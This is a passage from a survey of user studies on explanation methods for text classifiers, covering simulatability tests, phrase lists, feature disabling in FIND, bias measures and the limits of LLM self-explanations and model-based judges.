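People can easily predict a sentiment model's output without understanding the model. If the model labels 85% of reviews correctly, a person who ignores the model and judges every review correctly will match its output 85% of the time. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) prevented this by balancing their test between texts the model had labelled correctly and incorrectly. They also tested people on inputs that had not been explained to them, because an explanation can reveal the model's output.

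In one study, 32 students looked at examples of a model's predictions, then tried to predict its output on new inputs before and after seeing explanations. On excerpts from film reviews, they were right about 63% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised their accuracy by 1.0 percentage points, Anchors by 1.7, and the best of the five methods by 3.8. The margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so the study found no clear benefit on text but could not rule out a modest one.

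Later studies don't always take these precautions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants used explanations to predict a model's outputs on texts where its accuracy was between 80% and 90%. They had already classified the same texts themselves, so they could do well by repeating their own answers.

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of single predictions. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, also tested a list of words that matter across many texts. Their models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 60% of the time. One example review calls a hotel "not worth the money". A reader can tell from this phrase that the stay was bad, but not whether the model will call the review fake. The highlighted words in that review include "My" and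 "family", which few people would have guessed.

The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For every review, they guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the reviewer said about the stay. Participants saw explanations only during training, after each guess.

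To make the list, the researchers trained a linear model to copy a BERT classifier's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The copy's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of them. One group saw words highlighted according to the copy's weights. Another group also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The table gives the results for the groups that worked with BERT.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label changed | Average fall in confidence on test reviews |
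|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Highlights and 40-word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

After adjusting for differences in the test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated that the highlights and list together increased the share of changed labels by 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6) and the drop in confidence by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). For the highlights alone, the estimates were 7.3 and 5.0 points, and both intervals included zero. LIME and integrated gradients had no clear effect on the test reviews. No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, and the estimate for the list was −1.7 points (−6.9 to 3.6).

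The list probably helped with editing because a person needs only one or two influential words to shift the model's output. To predict that output, they have to weigh all the words in the review. The rule-based classifier made errors because it stopped at its first match instead of weighing them all. The list also gives people words to add, whereas highlights can only mark words already in the review. In the test phase, 18% of insertions contained a word from the list.

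This is the best evidence that a global list gives people usable knowledge of a text model. However, the list contained only single words and came from a linear copy that cannot represent negation, so a list of phrases might work better or worse.

### Choosing the better of two models

Singh and colleagues tested their phrase trees on 11 graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning. The trees show how a sentence's sentiment builds up as words combine. Each student made 36 comparisons between an accurate model and a damaged copy, three for each combination of four explanation methods and three datasets. For the Treebank, the researchers damaged the LSTM by shuffling 25% of its weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Every question showed explanations for two examples, one that only the accurate model got right and one that only the damaged copy got right, so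 students couldn't just choose the model with the correct answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the two models | Result for phrase trees and their image equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 85.8% and 79.8% | Better than integrated gradients and leave-one-out, but not clearly better than contextual decomposition without a tree |
| Handwritten digits | 97.7% and 79.6% | Similar to the other methods |
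| Photographs | 42.8% and 32.3% | The only method above chance, but its lead over the others could be chance (p-values of 0.07 to 0.15) |

On the Treebank, only the trees and plain contextual decomposition beat guessing. The benefit may therefore come from scoring phrases well rather than from arranging them in a tree. Each method's result for a dataset is based on 33 answers, and someone guessing would get 22 or more right about 4% of the time. The students judged the same three pairs of examples with all four methods, so the result might not hold for other sentences.

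The students then ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the accurate model. The trees ranked significantly higher than every other method on the Treebank and on photographs, where they averaged 3.5 out of a best possible 4. On digits, they were significantly ahead only of leave-one-out. But every prediction in this part was correct, so a method that made any prediction look reasonable would also have ranked highly. The rankings therefore don't show whether the trees help people distrust a model when they should.

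Shuffling weights also doesn't produce the kind of bad model people usually need to catch. A network that has learned an accident of its dataset may have coherent explanations that point to the wrong words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed a more realistic comparison in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They trained one network to sort scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics, and a second on a single narrow topic from each field. The first scored 0.94 and the second 0.85. People saw the words or phrases each network relied on and chose the more reasonable network. Wrong answers carried a larger penalty when people were confident.

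### Removing a fault

A person who finds a bad pattern needs a way to remove it. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let crowd workers switch off parts of a convolutional network. This kind of network passes filters over a text, each of which responds to sequences of a fixed length, and keeps each filter's strongest response as a feature. Their networks had 30 features, based on sequences of two, three or four words. The procedure was:

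1. For each feature, display the word sequences from the training texts that activate it most, with stronger ones in larger type.
2. Ask ten workers which class the sequences suggest, if any.
3. Switch off the feature if the majority answer differs from the class that the network uses it for.
4. Retrain the last layer with the remaining features.

The table shows the effect on the macro F-scores of networks tested both on the kind of text they were trained on and on other kinds.

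| Task | Features switched off | Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism or Christianity | 14.3 on average | Newsgroup posts, as in training | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| | | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Sentiment | 6 | Clothing reviews, as in training | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| | | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| | | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The newsgroup networks had learned to treat names such as "Keith" and "Gregg" as signs of atheism. These names helped with other posts from the same newsgroups but not with web pages, so switching off the features that responded to them lowered the score on the posts and raised it on the web pages. In the clothing reviews, one rejected feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but don't express a judgement. Removing such features made little difference, probably because most of the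 others were relevant to sentiment. The researchers did not compare these results with those from switching off the same number of features at random.

They also tried to reduce gender bias. One of their measures compares the overall rate of false positives with the rates for texts that mention men and women:

$$\text{FPED} = |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{men}}| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}|$$

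For networks that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', the workers' choices lowered this measure from 0.250 to 0.163 and the equivalent measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. The F-score fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

For networks that detected abusive language, however, the workers' choices increased the bias from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. The workers kept these features because the phrases fit the class, even though the features also contributed to the bias. When one annotator switched off every feature that involved gendered words, the bias fell to 0.205, but the F-score dropped from 0.783 to 0.743.

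The approach worked less well on recurrent networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 500 Yelp reviews and had workers rate the features. In the convolutional networks, switching off the ten best-rated features lowered the F-score from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743, so the ratings reflected how useful the features were. In the LSTMs, switching off the ten best-rated features had almost no effect (0.799 to 0.798), and switching off the middle ten lowered the score more (to 0.785). They suspect that their displays, which showed the three words with the highest and lowest relevance in each text, did not describe LSTM features accurately.

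The work for people also grows with the size of the model. BERT's final layer has 768 features, so having ten workers assess each one would require 7,680 answers. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work, which reads batches of training texts and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. Each proposal includes a short program that decides whether a text contains the pattern, so the pattern has an exact definition, unlike one shown as a cloud of example phrases. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier.

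### What makes a list hard to use

Arora and colleagues' list had 40 words, and participants spent 90 minutes on the study. A list from Murdoch and Szlam's method could be far longer and would contain many near-duplicates. If all four words of "not worth the money" pass the threshold, the search produces ten candidates from that phrase, including "not worth" and "worth the money". Other entries, such as "won't be back" and "never go back there", express the same complaint in different words. Grouping such entries would shorten the list but could hide differences in how the network treats them.

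The order of the list creates exceptions that readers can't see, because the 500th phrase decides a label only if none of the 499 phrases above it occurs in the text. A phrase's average score also doesn't show which reviews it pushes the network toward the opposite label in. Printing the number of occurrences beside each phrase would help readers identify rare phrases, and including a review in which the phrase had the opposite effect would help them see exceptions.

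Familiar phrases are convincing but teach the reader little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people classified texts with help from a model. In sentiment classification, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people could work out themselves. In detecting deceptive texts, they added considerably more, and people's decisions improved. The surprising entries on a sentiment list, such as "fart jokes", are therefore probably the most useful for finding faults in the model.

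People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its value. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them. In Arora and colleagues' study, people shown LIME highlights made 67% of their first substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, a higher share than with any other method, but the highlights didn't help them on the test reviews. A misleading explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on image classifiers in which people who had seen uninformative highlights predicted the classifier's behavior less well than people who had seen none.

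### Explanations written by language models

Current language models can explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of phrases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of the first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

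Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. They could also mislead people. One participant read that mail carriers had been compared with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, and that description would also fit a phrase list full of obvious complaints.

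Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use models as stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful highlighted words would be to people by training a second model to use them in predicting the first model's outputs. Hong and Roth's results suggest that such stand-ins may be unreliable. Explanations raised the accuracy of their weaker language-model judge by about 30 points and of their stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

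*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) investigates a possible reason such stand-ins are unreliable. When language models are given the class names, they may solve the task from prior knowledge and make little use of the explanation. For example, a language model that can recognize "not worth the money" as a complaint doesn't need a phrase list to predict that a sentiment network will label the review negative. As in the studies with people, a fairer test would include reviews that the network gets wrong.
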